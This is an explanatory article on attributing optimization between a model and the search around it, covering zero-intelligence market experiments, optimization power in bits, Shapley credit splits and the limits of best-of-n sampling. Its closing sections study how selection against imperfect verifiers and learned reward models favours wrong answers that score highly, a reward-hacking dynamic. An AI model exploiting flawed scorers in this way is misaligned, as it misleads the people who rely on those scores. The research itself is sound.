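# Where the optimization happens in AI systems: in the model, or in the search and selection around it

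## What it means to ask where the optimization happens

Many AI systems consist of a model and other programs around it. For example, a language model, which has learned from a large amount of text to produce more text, proposes answers to a problem. Other programs check those answers, discard most of them, and may prompt the model for more. When such a system proves a theorem or writes working software, the success may be due to the model, the checking, or both. Optimization here means a process that reliably produces outcomes that rank high on some measure and would be rare without that process. Asking where it happens means asking which part of the system fits that description. The answer matters because arguments about whether AI systems have goals of their own usually start from the model.

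Economists ran into the same problem in the early 1990s with a much simpler system.

### Random traders in a working market

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the human traders in a laboratory market with programs that made random bids. The market was a double auction, in which buyers and sellers can call out prices at any time and a deal goes through whenever a bid meets an asking price. Sunder's *The importance of structural rationality* recounts how the experiment came about. There were twelve traders, six on each side. Each seller had a private list of costs (for one of them, $34 for the first unit, $46 for the second, and so on), and each buyer had a private list of what the units were worth. Nobody knew the overall supply and demand, which crossed at a price between $82 and $86. When students, mostly from an MBA course,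 traded, prices quickly settled in the low eighties. When the students then wrote programs to trade for them, prices reached the same range more slowly and with more noise.

The students wanted to compete against their teachers, so Gode and Sunder wrote a one-line program too. As a seller, it asked a random price between its cost and $200, and as a buyer, it bid a random price between zero and its value. It had no memory and learned nothing. Its only constraint was that it never proposed a price at which it would lose money. Twelve copies trading with each other achieved around 99% of the largest total gains that any set of trades could yield, a measure called allocative efficiency. The students' efficiency was virtually the same. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result and found many bugs, but none of them changed it.

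They also ran the programs without the ban on losses, so a seller could ask for less than cost and a buyer could bid more than the good was worth. According to Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, efficiency was low and prices were extremely volatile without the ban, while efficiency was close to 100% with it.

A small example from Tubaro helps show why. Five buyers value a unit at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The total gain is largest when the three buyers with the highest values buy from the three sellers with the lowest costs, which yields 24 − 9 = 15. If all ten traders end up trading, the total gain is 30 − 25 = 5, a third of the maximum, regardless of who trades with whom. Traders who cannot refuse a loss will all end up trading if the market stays open long enough.

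But the ban alone does not prevent this. If the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on down, nobody loses money, but the total is still 5. The market does better because the auction lets only the highest bid and the lowest ask stand at any moment. Buyers with high values make higher bids on average and sellers with low costs make lower asks, so they tend to trade with each other first and leave before the others can interfere.

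Random traders were almost as efficient as traders that learned from past bids, but their prices were less steady. In *Reducing Price Fluctuation in Continuous Double Auctions*, Niu, Cai and colleagues (2006) found that random traders under the ban reached 95.7% efficiency, while the learners reached 99.2%. The random traders' prices strayed from the equilibrium price by about 16% of its value, compared with about 4% for the learners.

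### Whose rule is the ban?

Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, regardless of the traders' motivation or intelligence. That conclusion depends on counting the ban on trading at a loss as part of the structure. They treated the ban as a budget constraint that the market imposes on every trader.

Gjerstad and Shachat reject this in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, which circulated from 2007 and was published in 2021. A market can sensibly stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but there is no reason for it to stop her from bidding more than the good is worth to her. Nor could it, because only she knows what the good is worth to her. Enforcing such a limit would require interrogating and searching buyers and confiscating any surplus cash. So the programs were following a rule of conduct that game theorists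 call individual rationality, which is never to enter a trade that leaves you worse off. On this reading, the comparison between the two sets of random traders supports the opposite conclusion, since only the traders' behavior changed.

They also deny that prices converged at all. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with random traders, 1.74 with a simple model of learning, and 1.70 with people.

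Tubaro agrees that the ban on losses belongs to the trader but sees less rationality in it. A trader who avoids losses improves her position but may fall far short of making it as good as possible. Tubaro also finds some rationality in the original design's rule that buyers trade their most valuable units first and sellers their cheapest. It is unclear how much this ordering mattered. Gode and Sunder got similar results when each trader had a single unit and no ordering was possible, but another team, which replenished supply and demand as units sold, saw no tendency towards equilibrium.

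Sunder has since partly agreed with his critics. His later account describes the no-loss rule as a condition of individual rationality, though one so weak that it is "almost indistinguishable" from the constraints that markets impose anyway. The critics seem to be right on this narrow point, but their own conclusion goes too far. Gjerstad and Shachat write that individual rationality is both necessary and sufficient for an efficient allocation. It is not sufficient without the right trading rules, because in Tubaro's badly paired market every trade is individually rational and traders still miss two thirds of the gains.

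Both sides accept the efficiency figures. They disagree mostly about whether the ban counts as part of the trader, and the code is the same either way. If the ban is part of the trader, the traders have a modest competence that the auction puts to use; otherwise, they are pure noise and the market does all the optimization.

### The same line in an AI system

The generator is the part of the system that proposes candidates, and the evaluator scores or checks them. The outer loop is the process around the generator that draws candidates, has the evaluator score them, keeps some, and may start again from those. An agent is whatever part of the system people regard as pursuing an aim by choosing what to do. An engineer could identify the first three as components, but someone has to decide which part of the system counts as the agent.

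In the market, the random-number line is the generator. The no-loss rule and the auction's ranking both evaluate its proposals. The rule blocks bad ones before anyone sees them, and the ranking keeps only the best bid and the best ask. The auction is also the outer loop, since it collects new bids, matches them and removes the traded units from the market.

A language model can take the place of the random trader. A script samples a hundred versions of a program from the model, runs each one against a set of tests, and returns one that passes. The model generates the versions, the tests evaluate them, and the script is the outer loop. The person who receives the program sees only one attempt, which works. The comparison is imperfect because a language model is far from a random-number generator. Random characters would practically never pass the tests, so the model must be contributing something,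 even if most of its hundred attempts fail.

One could count only the model as the agent in this set-up. A customer who buys the model and its filter as one product will naturally include the filter. A model may also write drafts, check them and discard the bad ones while producing one answer, in which case some of the evaluation happens inside the model.

Gjerstad and Shachat's argument suggests classifying such cases by the information each check needs. A programmer's tests can run without access to the model, so they are outside it. A filter that keeps the answers the model rates most likely to be correct uses information held in the model, much as the no-loss rule uses a value that only the trader knows. Counting that filter as part of the surroundings would repeat Gode and Sunder's mistake.

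A better auction rule can also do some of the work of cleverer traders in steadying prices. Niu and colleagues kept their random traders the same but changed how the auction set prices, averaging over the last four matched pairs of offers. Prices then strayed by about 12% instead of 16%, with no change in efficiency.

### Selection, control and systems without an optimizer

So far "optimization" has meant anything that gets good results, which is too broad. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski divides it into selection and control. Selection chooses among candidates that the process can produce, try out and compare, and only the final choice counts. The simplest case is a filter, which accepts or rejects each candidate in a single pass. Control steers one course of events as it unfolds. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which senses its target's position and adjusts its flight,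 but can fly only one path.

The difference affects how we measure optimization. For a selection process, the obvious baseline is a candidate picked at random, and we can see how much worse it does. For the missile, we have to imagine a range of flights that never took place and decide which of them would count as not steering, and people may reasonably disagree about that.

Selection and control are often nested. A chess program has to steer a single game, where every move counts, and it chooses each move by searching through many possible ones. In the filtered language model, control sits inside selection. Writing one program is closer to control, since each line limits what can sensibly follow, while drawing a hundred programs and keeping one is selection. Demski wrote partly in reply to a definition of the mesa-optimizer as a trained model that itself searches over options using an objective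 represented inside it. That definition covers selection but not control. He does not state his own distinction formally, and he ends by admitting to some confusion about it. *Defining optimization*, an outline of research on the problem, notes that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system.

Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization*, proposes a definition of optimization that doesn't require an optimizer. He defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from any of a broad range of starting configurations towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and that keeps doing so when disturbed. His simplest example is a short program that calculates the square root of two by starting from a guess and improving it step by step. If someone overwrites the current guess with some other number halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.414.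 Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if its data were changed like this. A bottle cap doesn't meet the definition because it keeps water in but does nothing to bring back a molecule that has escaped.

Some of these systems divide neatly into a part that does the work and a part that undergoes it, such as a robot and the vase it moves. A tree grows towards its full size and recovers from the loss of a branch, or even of its trunk, but it has no separate part that makes the rest grow. Its DNA achieves nothing without the cells that read it and the roots and leaves that feed them. Flint also considers whether a person's liver is optimizing for income, since the person would earn no money without it. He compares this to asking whether the fuel pump is the true engine of a car's movement. Both questions rest on the assumption that one part must be uniquely responsible, but often no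 single part is.

The random-trader market barely meets Flint's definition. If someone deletes every standing bid halfway through, new ones soon arrive and the traders still collect most of the gains from trade. But if someone forces through one bad trade, the traders can't undo it, because the units have left the market.

Asking where the optimization happens can still be meaningful for AI. A model, a set of tests and a script are separate things, often in separate files, and an engineer can remove any of them and see what happens. They are far easier to separate than the parts of a tree. The question is difficult because "where" combines three questions: which part caused the result, which part represents the goal, and which part would continue towards the goal if the others were gone.

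The question about causes has no single answer for the market. Removing the ban makes efficiency collapse. Keeping the ban but pairing the traders badly can reduce efficiency to a third, and replacing the random traders with learners raises it by a few points. Each result describes one comparison, and together they do not show what percentage of the efficiency is due to the auction.

No part of the market represents the goal. Each program has its own costs or values, the auction ranks prices, and the large total gain isn't represented anywhere until an economist adds it up. With the filtered language model, however, the tests specify what counts as success. The model may represent that too, or it may only produce text of a kind that often passes. We would have to look inside the model to find out.

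Traders who look the same in an auction can differ in what they would do without it. A random bidder would go on printing random numbers, while people would still try to trade. Gjerstad and Shachat recount a 1948 experiment in which Edward Chamberlin had people meet at random and haggle. Prices were volatile and the traders captured only a fraction of the available gains, but they did find each other and trade. A language model without its tests is somewhere in between. It would go on writing programs, and some of them would work. It might also try to get a working program, for example by writing its own tests when nobody supplied any. We can't tell whether it would from the one program handed to the customer, because a model that gets it right only once in a hundred tries could have produced the same file.

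## Measuring how much each part contributes

Removing a part shows whether a system needs it. To say how much the part contributes, we also need a unit.

### Optimization power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His measure needs a ranking of outcomes from worst to best, and a baseline that gives the probability of each outcome when nothing is optimizing. In the simplest baseline, every possible outcome is equally likely. We add up the baseline probability of all outcomes at least as good as the one reached, which tells us how small a target the process hit. Many targets are astronomically small, so Yudkowsky takes a logarithm:

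optimization power = −log₂(baseline probability of doing at least as well)

The result is in bits. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), reaching the second best of eight equally likely outcomes takes 2 bits, because the chance of doing at least that well is 2/8, or a quarter. Each additional bit halves that chance.

The formula doesn't depend on how the process reached the outcome. A working program gets the same number of bits whether a person wrote it or a script found it by chance after a million attempts. To measure how much each part of a system contributes, we have to compare how often the system succeeds with and without that part.

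### Dividing the bits between model and loop

In a hypothetical programming task graded pass or fail, a generator that types random characters passes with probability 10⁻³⁰, and a language model passes with probability 10⁻³. An outer loop draws 1,000 independent samples from the model, tests them with a check that never errs, and returns one that passes. The loop fails only if all 1,000 samples fail, which has a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.368, so the system succeeds about 63% of the time.

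The model's chance of success is 10²⁷ times the random generator's, and the loop multiplies the model's chance by 632. Logarithms turn these multiplications into additions:

log₂(0.632 / 10⁻³⁰) = log₂(0.001 / 10⁻³⁰) + log₂(0.632 / 0.001)

99.0 bits = 89.7 bits + 9.3 bits

By this measure, the model supplies about 91% of the optimization and the loop 9%. A successful program is worth 99.7 bits, since the baseline chance of one is 10⁻³⁰. The model and the loop account for all but 0.7 of those bits, and the rest is luck, because the system could also have failed.

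We could also add the loop first. A thousand random strings have a 10⁻²⁷ chance of containing a success, so the loop adds 10.0 bits. Replacing the random generator with the model then adds 89.0 bits. The order makes a small difference because 1,000 samples from the model sometimes include two or more successes, and the loop can use only one.

The loop contributes few bits because doubling the number of samples at most doubles the chance of success, so each doubling adds at most one bit. Matching the full system with random characters would take about 10³⁰ samples, or roughly 30 trillion years at a billion samples a second.

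### The Shapley value splits the credit in half

Game theorists have another way to divide a joint result. The Shapley value of a part is the improvement it makes when it joins the system, averaged over every order in which the parts could join. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, apply it to the modules of AI agents. For part i in a system of n parts, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

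Here S runs over every set of parts that leaves out i, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v is the performance with only those parts in place. With two parts there are two orders, each with a weight of one half. The programming task needs four success probabilities:

| | One sample, no selection | 1,000 samples, perfect check |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻²⁷ |
| Language model | 0.001 | 0.632 |

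If the model comes first, it adds 0.001 and the loop then adds 0.631. If the loop comes first, it adds practically nothing and the model then adds 0.632. The averages are 0.317 for the model and 0.316 for the loop, so each gets about half the credit.

One method gives the model 91% of the credit and the Shapley calculation gives it 50%, using the same four numbers, and both answers are right. The Shapley calculation here divides up successes. About 632 of 1,000 runs of the full system succeed, and almost all of those successes would be lost if either part were missing. If two companies each supplied one part and had to split a fee for each success, an even split would make sense.

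Each bit is a factor of two, so the number of bits a part contributes measures how much more of the other part it would take to replace it. The model would have to succeed 632 times as often to make the loop unnecessary, and the loop would have to be about 10²⁷ times as large to do without the model.

The disagreement comes from the scale and has little to do with Shapley's averaging. When contributions are measured in bits, the Shapley value is 89.4 bits for the model and 9.6 bits for the loop, close to the original split.

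Measuring in bits can also attribute most of the optimization to the loop. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the optimization power of an action as the average number of bits over its possible outcomes. Failure is worth zero bits and success 99.7, so the model alone averages 0.1 bits and the full system averages 63. By this measure, adding the loop to the model accounts for nearly all of the full system's optimization power. These averages are proportional to the probability of success, so a Shapley split of them is again half and half. A claim that the model contributed most of the bits is therefore incomplete without the calculation behind it.

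### The replacement test

The replacement test swaps one part of a system for a random or simpler one to see how much of the result remains. The table above gives a two-by-two design for this test, in which the generator is either the model or random, and selection is either present or absent. Gode and Sunder ran part of such a test when they put random traders in a market with and without the ban on losses.

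If a system still succeeds when a random generator replaces the model, the loop contributes most to the result, and if it still succeeds without selection, the model does. The system in the programming example fails after either change, so it needs both the model and selection.

A cleaner way to measure the effect of selection is to compare the full system with one that draws all 1,000 samples and picks one at random. Drawing only one sample would remove 999 calls to the model as well as the check. Picking at random has the same 0.001 chance of success as drawing a single sample, so the gain must come from using the check to choose among the samples, not from the extra computing.

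Measuring the random generator is much harder, because nobody can observe an event with a probability of 10⁻³⁰. If a million random strings all failed, an experimenter could conclude only that their chance of success is probably below about three in a million. That would put the model's contribution at 8.4 bits or more, but she couldn't tell whether it was larger than the loop's 9.3. Yudkowsky expected exact values to be out of reach for most real problems. The even Shapley split depends less on this measurement, because it is nearly the same whether the random generator's chance is 10⁻³⁰ or one in a million.

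Researchers therefore often replace a part with a weaker one instead of a random one. Yang and colleagues divided an agent into four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, all run by default by a small model, Llama3-8b-instruct. They put the model under test into every combination of modules, 16 in total, and measured success on tasks ranging from online shopping to theorem proving. They chose the small model partly because its moderate success rates left room to see a change. Each module's score thus measures the tested model's advantage in that module over Llama3-8b-instruct, which already has some skill.

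In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) kept the model fixed and tested all 32 combinations of five optional harness components: planning instructions, tools, memory, a format for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt to reflect on each step. When Llama-3.1-8B answered questions that need several facts, scored from 0 to 1, tools had a Shapley value of 0.177 and planning had −0.029, meaning that adding planning made the answers worse on average.

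On a set of school math problems, the small model got 24% right with all five components and 42% without the planning instructions. Testing only the complete harness would not have shown that these instructions lowered accuracy. The figures come from only 100 questions, and the models were mostly small, so the exact values may not carry over to stronger systems.

Full tests like this quickly become impractical because each additional component doubles the number of combinations. *SkillShapley* (2026) therefore estimates Shapley values for the individual steps of written procedures that agents follow, using a limited number of runs instead of running an agent on every version of a procedure.

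### Lewontin on causes that interact

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974) doubted that it means much to assign each cause a share of the result. When two bricklayers build a wall together, we can count each man's bricks to see how much of it he built. But if one of them only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be an absurd way to divide the credit. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

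Geneticists had tried to get around this by estimating heritability, the share of the differences in height within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Lewontin objected that this is a different quantity, and that it depends on which genes and environments the population happens to contain. If everyone has the same version of a gene, that gene accounts for none of the variation, however important it is for growth. Heritability also doesn't predict what an intervention would do, because a trait that is fully heritable in a population today can still change completely after a simple change in the environment.

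The model and its loop are like Lewontin's bricks and mortar, because 0.631 of the 0.632 chance of success requires both. Removing the loop cuts the success rate from 63% to 0.1%, even though the model supplies 91% of the bits. Concluding from the 91% figure that the loop hardly matters would be the kind of mistake Lewontin warned about.

He allowed an exception for additive causes, where each makes the same difference whatever the other is doing. In that case, their shares do reflect how the causes work. The programming example is close to additive when measured in bits, since the loop adds 10.0 bits to the random generator and 9.3 to the model, but only because success is rare. If the model succeeded half the time on its own, the loop could add at most one bit, because the success rate can't exceed 100%. The Shapley split of the probabilities would also shift, to 75% for the model and 25%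 for the loop, even though the loop hadn't changed.

Liu's results show the same dependence in real systems. An additive formula accounts for 92% of the variation among the 32 harnesses around Llama-3.1-8B, and Liu concludes that engineers can assess each component independently. Lewontin had already argued against this inference, because interactions that look small within a narrow range may be large outside it. Liu's comparison with a bigger model supports Lewontin's argument. Adding reflection to tools lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 0.072 and raised Llama-3.1-70B's by the same amount. These were single runs, so the exact match means little, but a component that helps one model and hurts another has no fixed value. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, tools alone did about as well as all five components.

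Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the norm of reaction, a table of the trait produced by each combination of genes and environment. In one such table for fruit fly larvae, many genetic types change rank across three temperatures. The equivalent for an AI system is the success rate in all four cells, preferably for several models and several loop sizes. A reader can use those rates to calculate any of the shares above, but can't work backward from a share to the rates.

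### Choosing the baseline

The model's 89.7 bits depend on comparing it with random characters. Suppose we compare it instead with random programs that follow the rules of the programming language, and that these pass with probability 10⁻¹². The model is then worth 29.9 bits. The other 59.8, two thirds of the original total, were for writing valid code. The loop's 9.3 bits don't change, so its share rises from 9% to 24%.

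We could also use last year's model as the baseline. If that model passes once in 10,000 tries, the new one adds only 3.3 bits and the loop's share is 74%. The loop's Shapley share also rises, from 50% to 57%. A company deciding whether to pay for the new model would find this baseline more useful than random characters. The choice is harder for someone asking whether the model pursues a goal, because a baseline of random characters credits the model for spelling and grammar as well as for anything that might count as pursuing a goal.

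Yudkowsky bases the baseline on belief, so the number of bits reflects how surprised we would be by the outcome if we thought no optimizer was present. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that this makes finding the right baseline "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and the measure can reflect that difference only if the baseline does. Another reader worried that someone who could predict a system perfectly would never be surprised by it, and so would never see an optimizer. Defenders replied that surprise is measured relative to the assumption that there is no optimizer, whatever the observer actually believes. That answers the second worry but leaves open how to choose the baseline.

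A better formula may not remove these difficulties. A sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), lists properties that a measure of optimization ought to have and proves that no measure can have all of them.

### Rarity, difficulty and cost

Bits also measure how rare a solution is, not how hard it is to produce, so they capture less than the word "power" suggests. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, a reader compared two tasks that each require a string of ten million ones and zeros. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so a solution is worth 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must be a music file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so a solution is worth fewer bits, even though writing the song is clearly harder.

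Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because we immediately see a short program that solves it. Someone who could only submit random strings to a checker would find it the harder of the two. His measure deliberately captures how rare a solution is, not how much effort it takes to find. A blind search needs more effort to find a rarer solution, but a language model can recognize a shortcut, so it may do very little work to find a solution that measures many bits.

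Bits also don't measure how much a system does to reach its goal. Another reader imagined an AI whose only aim is to stop a coin from landing heads. Even if it vaporized the coin and then built a structure around the sun to power endless checks that the coin was gone, it would have exerted only about one bit of optimization.

An outcome can also rank much higher without being much better. In a discussion titled *How to measure optimisation power*, a commenter imagined a problem where solutions have values between 0 and 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimization is enough to reach that half, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

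Resource use needs separate treatment. A day after the original proposal, Yudkowsky suggested in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008) that intelligence is closer to optimization power divided by the resources used, or by the optimization that had already gone into building the system. Bits per second would be a poor substitute because, as a later discussion of the original post noted, running a desk calculator a billion times faster wouldn't make it intelligent.

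These two ways of counting resources give very different results for the programming example. To get its 9.3 bits, the loop has to call the model repeatedly on every task, about 632 times on average if it stops at the first success and 1,000 times if it doesn't. A single call is enough to use the model's 89.7 bits, but the model has to be trained first. Yudkowsky made a similar point about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which its programmers built once but which had to search afresh in every game. Whether the model or the loop uses fewer resources per bit therefore depends on how many tasks the training is spread over.

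## Drawing many samples and keeping the best

The programming example uses best-of-n, the simplest outer loop in common use. The system draws n independent answers to the same prompt and returns the one the evaluator scores highest, or any that passes if the evaluator is a pass-or-fail check.

The calculation from that example works for any number of samples. If each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

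1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p, the chance that a single sample succeeds, is 0.001, it takes 693 samples to reach an even chance of at least one success and about 3,000 to reach 95%. These figures cover only the chance that a good answer is among the samples, and the evaluator still has to find it.

### The factor-of-n limit

Best-of-n can make any kind of output at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample. Suppose a model produces a valid proof with probability p. The system can return a valid proof only if at least one of the n samples contains one. Each sample does so with probability p, so the probability that at least one does can't exceed n × p. This limit holds however accurate the evaluator is.

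If a model produces a certain kind of proof once in a billion samples, drawing 1,000 samples raises the chance of getting one to at most one in a million. Conversely, if a system that draws 1,000 samples returns a valid proof in 30% of its runs, the model alone must produce one in at least three of every 10,000 samples on average.

The same limit applies to unwanted outputs. If one sample in 10,000 contains an error that gets a very high score, nearly 10% of the answers returned at n = 1,000 can contain that error.

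The limit applies to a single round of independent samples. In cumulative selection, each round starts from the samples kept from the previous one, so the factor can apply again in every round.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each answer, assuming that no two answers have the same score. Let F(y) be the chance that one sample scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y when all n samples score no higher than y but not all of them score lower, which has this probability:

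F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

The difference is at most n times the chance of getting y in one sample, F(y) − F⁻(y). So the limit also holds for each individual answer.

### Divergence and the best score

Researchers usually use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far best-of-n moves a system's answers from those of its model. For each answer, we take the logarithm of how many times more likely selection made it, then average over the answers the system returns. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Selection can't make any answer more than n times as likely, so the divergence can't exceed log n.

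A slightly lower bound comes from replacing each answer's score with its percentile u, a number between 0 and 1. A single sample is equally likely to land at any percentile, while the best of n has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of that density is log n + (n − 1) log u. For the best of n samples, log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is:

log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound on the true divergence, and that the gap can be large. If a model outputs heads or tails with equal probability and the evaluator prefers heads, selection can at most double the chance of heads. The true divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when the model rarely gives the same answer twice.

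Scores rise even more slowly than the divergence. The last column of this table gives the average score of the best sample when scores follow a normal distribution, in standard deviations above the model's average:

| Samples | Largest divergence (nats) | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 4.9 |

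Going from 1,000 samples to a million takes a thousand times as much compute and adds less than two standard deviations. Other ways of choosing answers wouldn't do much better for the same divergence. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if true quality is normally distributed, a method with divergence K can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations on average. With 1,000 samples, best-of-n has a divergence of 5.9 nats, which gives a limit of 3.4 standard deviations, and with a perfect evaluator it gains 3.2.

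### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how much repeated sampling helps. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on two sets of math word problems, a set of formal proofs and a set of competitive programming problems. They drew up to 250 per problem on SWE-bench Lite, which asks models to fix real bugs in software projects. The main measure was coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample was correct.

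Coverage rose on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with one. On the programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000.

For a single problem, the chance of success rises from 10% to 95% as the number of samples grows about thirtyfold. Coverage of a whole set of problems rises much more gradually because the problems differ in difficulty. For many models and tasks, Brown and colleagues fit this coverage with the curve exp(a·kᵇ), where k is the number of samples and a and b are constants.

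None of the eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved any of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. Drawing n samples multiplies the chance of success by at most n, so even 10,000 attempts don't help much if the model practically never writes a correct program.

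Sampling a weak model repeatedly can also be cheaper than using a stronger one. With the same harness and at 2024 prices, five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total. One attempt per bug fixed 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

However, these figures only hold if someone can tell which attempt worked. Brown and colleagues used the benchmark's own tests, which a programmer facing a new bug wouldn't have. Even these tests had flaws. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of problems had tests that could give different results for the same code. In the programming set, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

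The math problems show how much the benefit of drawing more samples depends on telling right answers from wrong ones. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the harder set of word problems, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000. When a majority vote or a learned scorer had to pick the answer, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Brown and colleagues also read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to the easier word problems and found that over 90% of it was valid, so these answers were mostly not lucky guesses.

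All these models are much weaker than today's. Better models get more answers right on the first attempt, so repeated sampling can add less, but on hard problems a system still needs a way to identify the right answer.

### A verifier that passes wrong answers

Suppose a model is right in 0.1% of its samples, and the verifier passes every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 samples, all 100 right answers pass, along with 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones. Only about 9% of the accepted answers (100 of 1,099) are right.

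Drawing more samples makes it more likely that something passes, but it doesn't change this percentage. With 1,000 samples, the system almost always has an answer to return, and that answer is wrong about 91% of the time. With a perfect check, the same model and number of samples would succeed 63% of the time. By the measure used earlier, the loop contributes 6.5 bits instead of 9.3.

If a verifier passes a fraction f of wrong answers, it can raise the proportion of right answers by at most a factor of 1/f. Here that limit is 100, however many samples we draw. For 90% of the accepted answers to be right, the verifier could pass only about one in 9,000 wrong answers. Improving the model would also work. If the model were right 10% of the time, 92% of the answers accepted by the original verifier would be right.

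In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on two sets of simple programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each has a basic set of tests and a later, much more thorough one. The researchers used the basic tests as the verifier and the thorough ones to decide whether a program was correct. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A program that also cut off everything after the decimal point passed the basic tests, because those tests used only whole numbers.

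Weaker models wrote more of these false positives, or incorrect programs that pass the basic tests. For several models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no number of samples would raise those models to GPT-4o's accuracy. Using the same tests to select and grade programs would have hidden the problem completely.

The risk of accepting a wrong program also grew with the number of attempts. Each sample is independent of the earlier ones, but tasks differ in difficulty, and those that need more attempts tend to be hard. Stroebl and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval with a simple model in which 58% of the tasks are easy and the rest are hard. The language model solves an easy task 87% of the time and a hard one 13% of the time. Every correct program passes the tests, and so do a quarter of the wrong ones. Then 84%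 of the programs accepted on the first attempt are correct. But if the first two attempts fail the tests, the chance that the task is easy is 3%, and a program accepted on the third attempt is correct 42% of the time.

So it can be better to stop sampling early. When accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama models tested, even ignoring the computation used. If the harm is great enough, it is best not to try at all. These results are for short programs and tests written by people. A proof checker that never accepts an invalid proof avoids the problem of accepting wrong answers.

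### Over-optimizing a learned scorer

Many tasks have no test to run, so developers train a model, usually called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score. Best-of-n then selects the answer with the highest score, which may not be the best answer because the score is only a prediction.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) without paying for many human judgments. They used a scorer with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality of each answer. They then trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and used these to select answers.

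As n grew, true quality rose at first and then fell, even as the small scorer's own ratings kept rising. With d for the square root of the divergence, the change in true quality followed this formula:

R = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the scorer. True quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times what it was at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it in an experiment with n up to 60,000. Larger scorers and more training data both raised the peak.

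Random error in the scorer explains part of this. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of the top score's lead over the mean score then comes from true quality and half from noise. At n = 1,000, the gain in true quality is about 2.3 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 without noise. But true quality would still rise with every increase in n, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues concluded that something else must cause the fall, such as noise with a different distribution.

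"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, needed far more divergence from the original model than best-of-n to get similar results. The paper therefore advises against using divergence to compare how much optimization different methods have done.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, have since worked out why more samples can hurt. They compare best-of-n with an ideal way of answering and bound how far it falls short. For scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, the bound is:

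C · log(1/ε)/n + √n · ε

C measures how much more often the ideal method gives good answers than the model does, and ε is the scorer's typical error on the model's ordinary samples. The left-hand term shrinks as n grows, because a larger set of samples is more likely to contain a good answer. The other term follows from the factor-of-n limit. Selection can make badly scored answers up to n times as common, so the average squared error can grow from ε² to n·ε², whose square root is √n · ε. If ε is 0.01, the possible loss is 0.1 at 100 samples and 1 at 10,000, which is the entire scale. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss grows at this rate in some cases.

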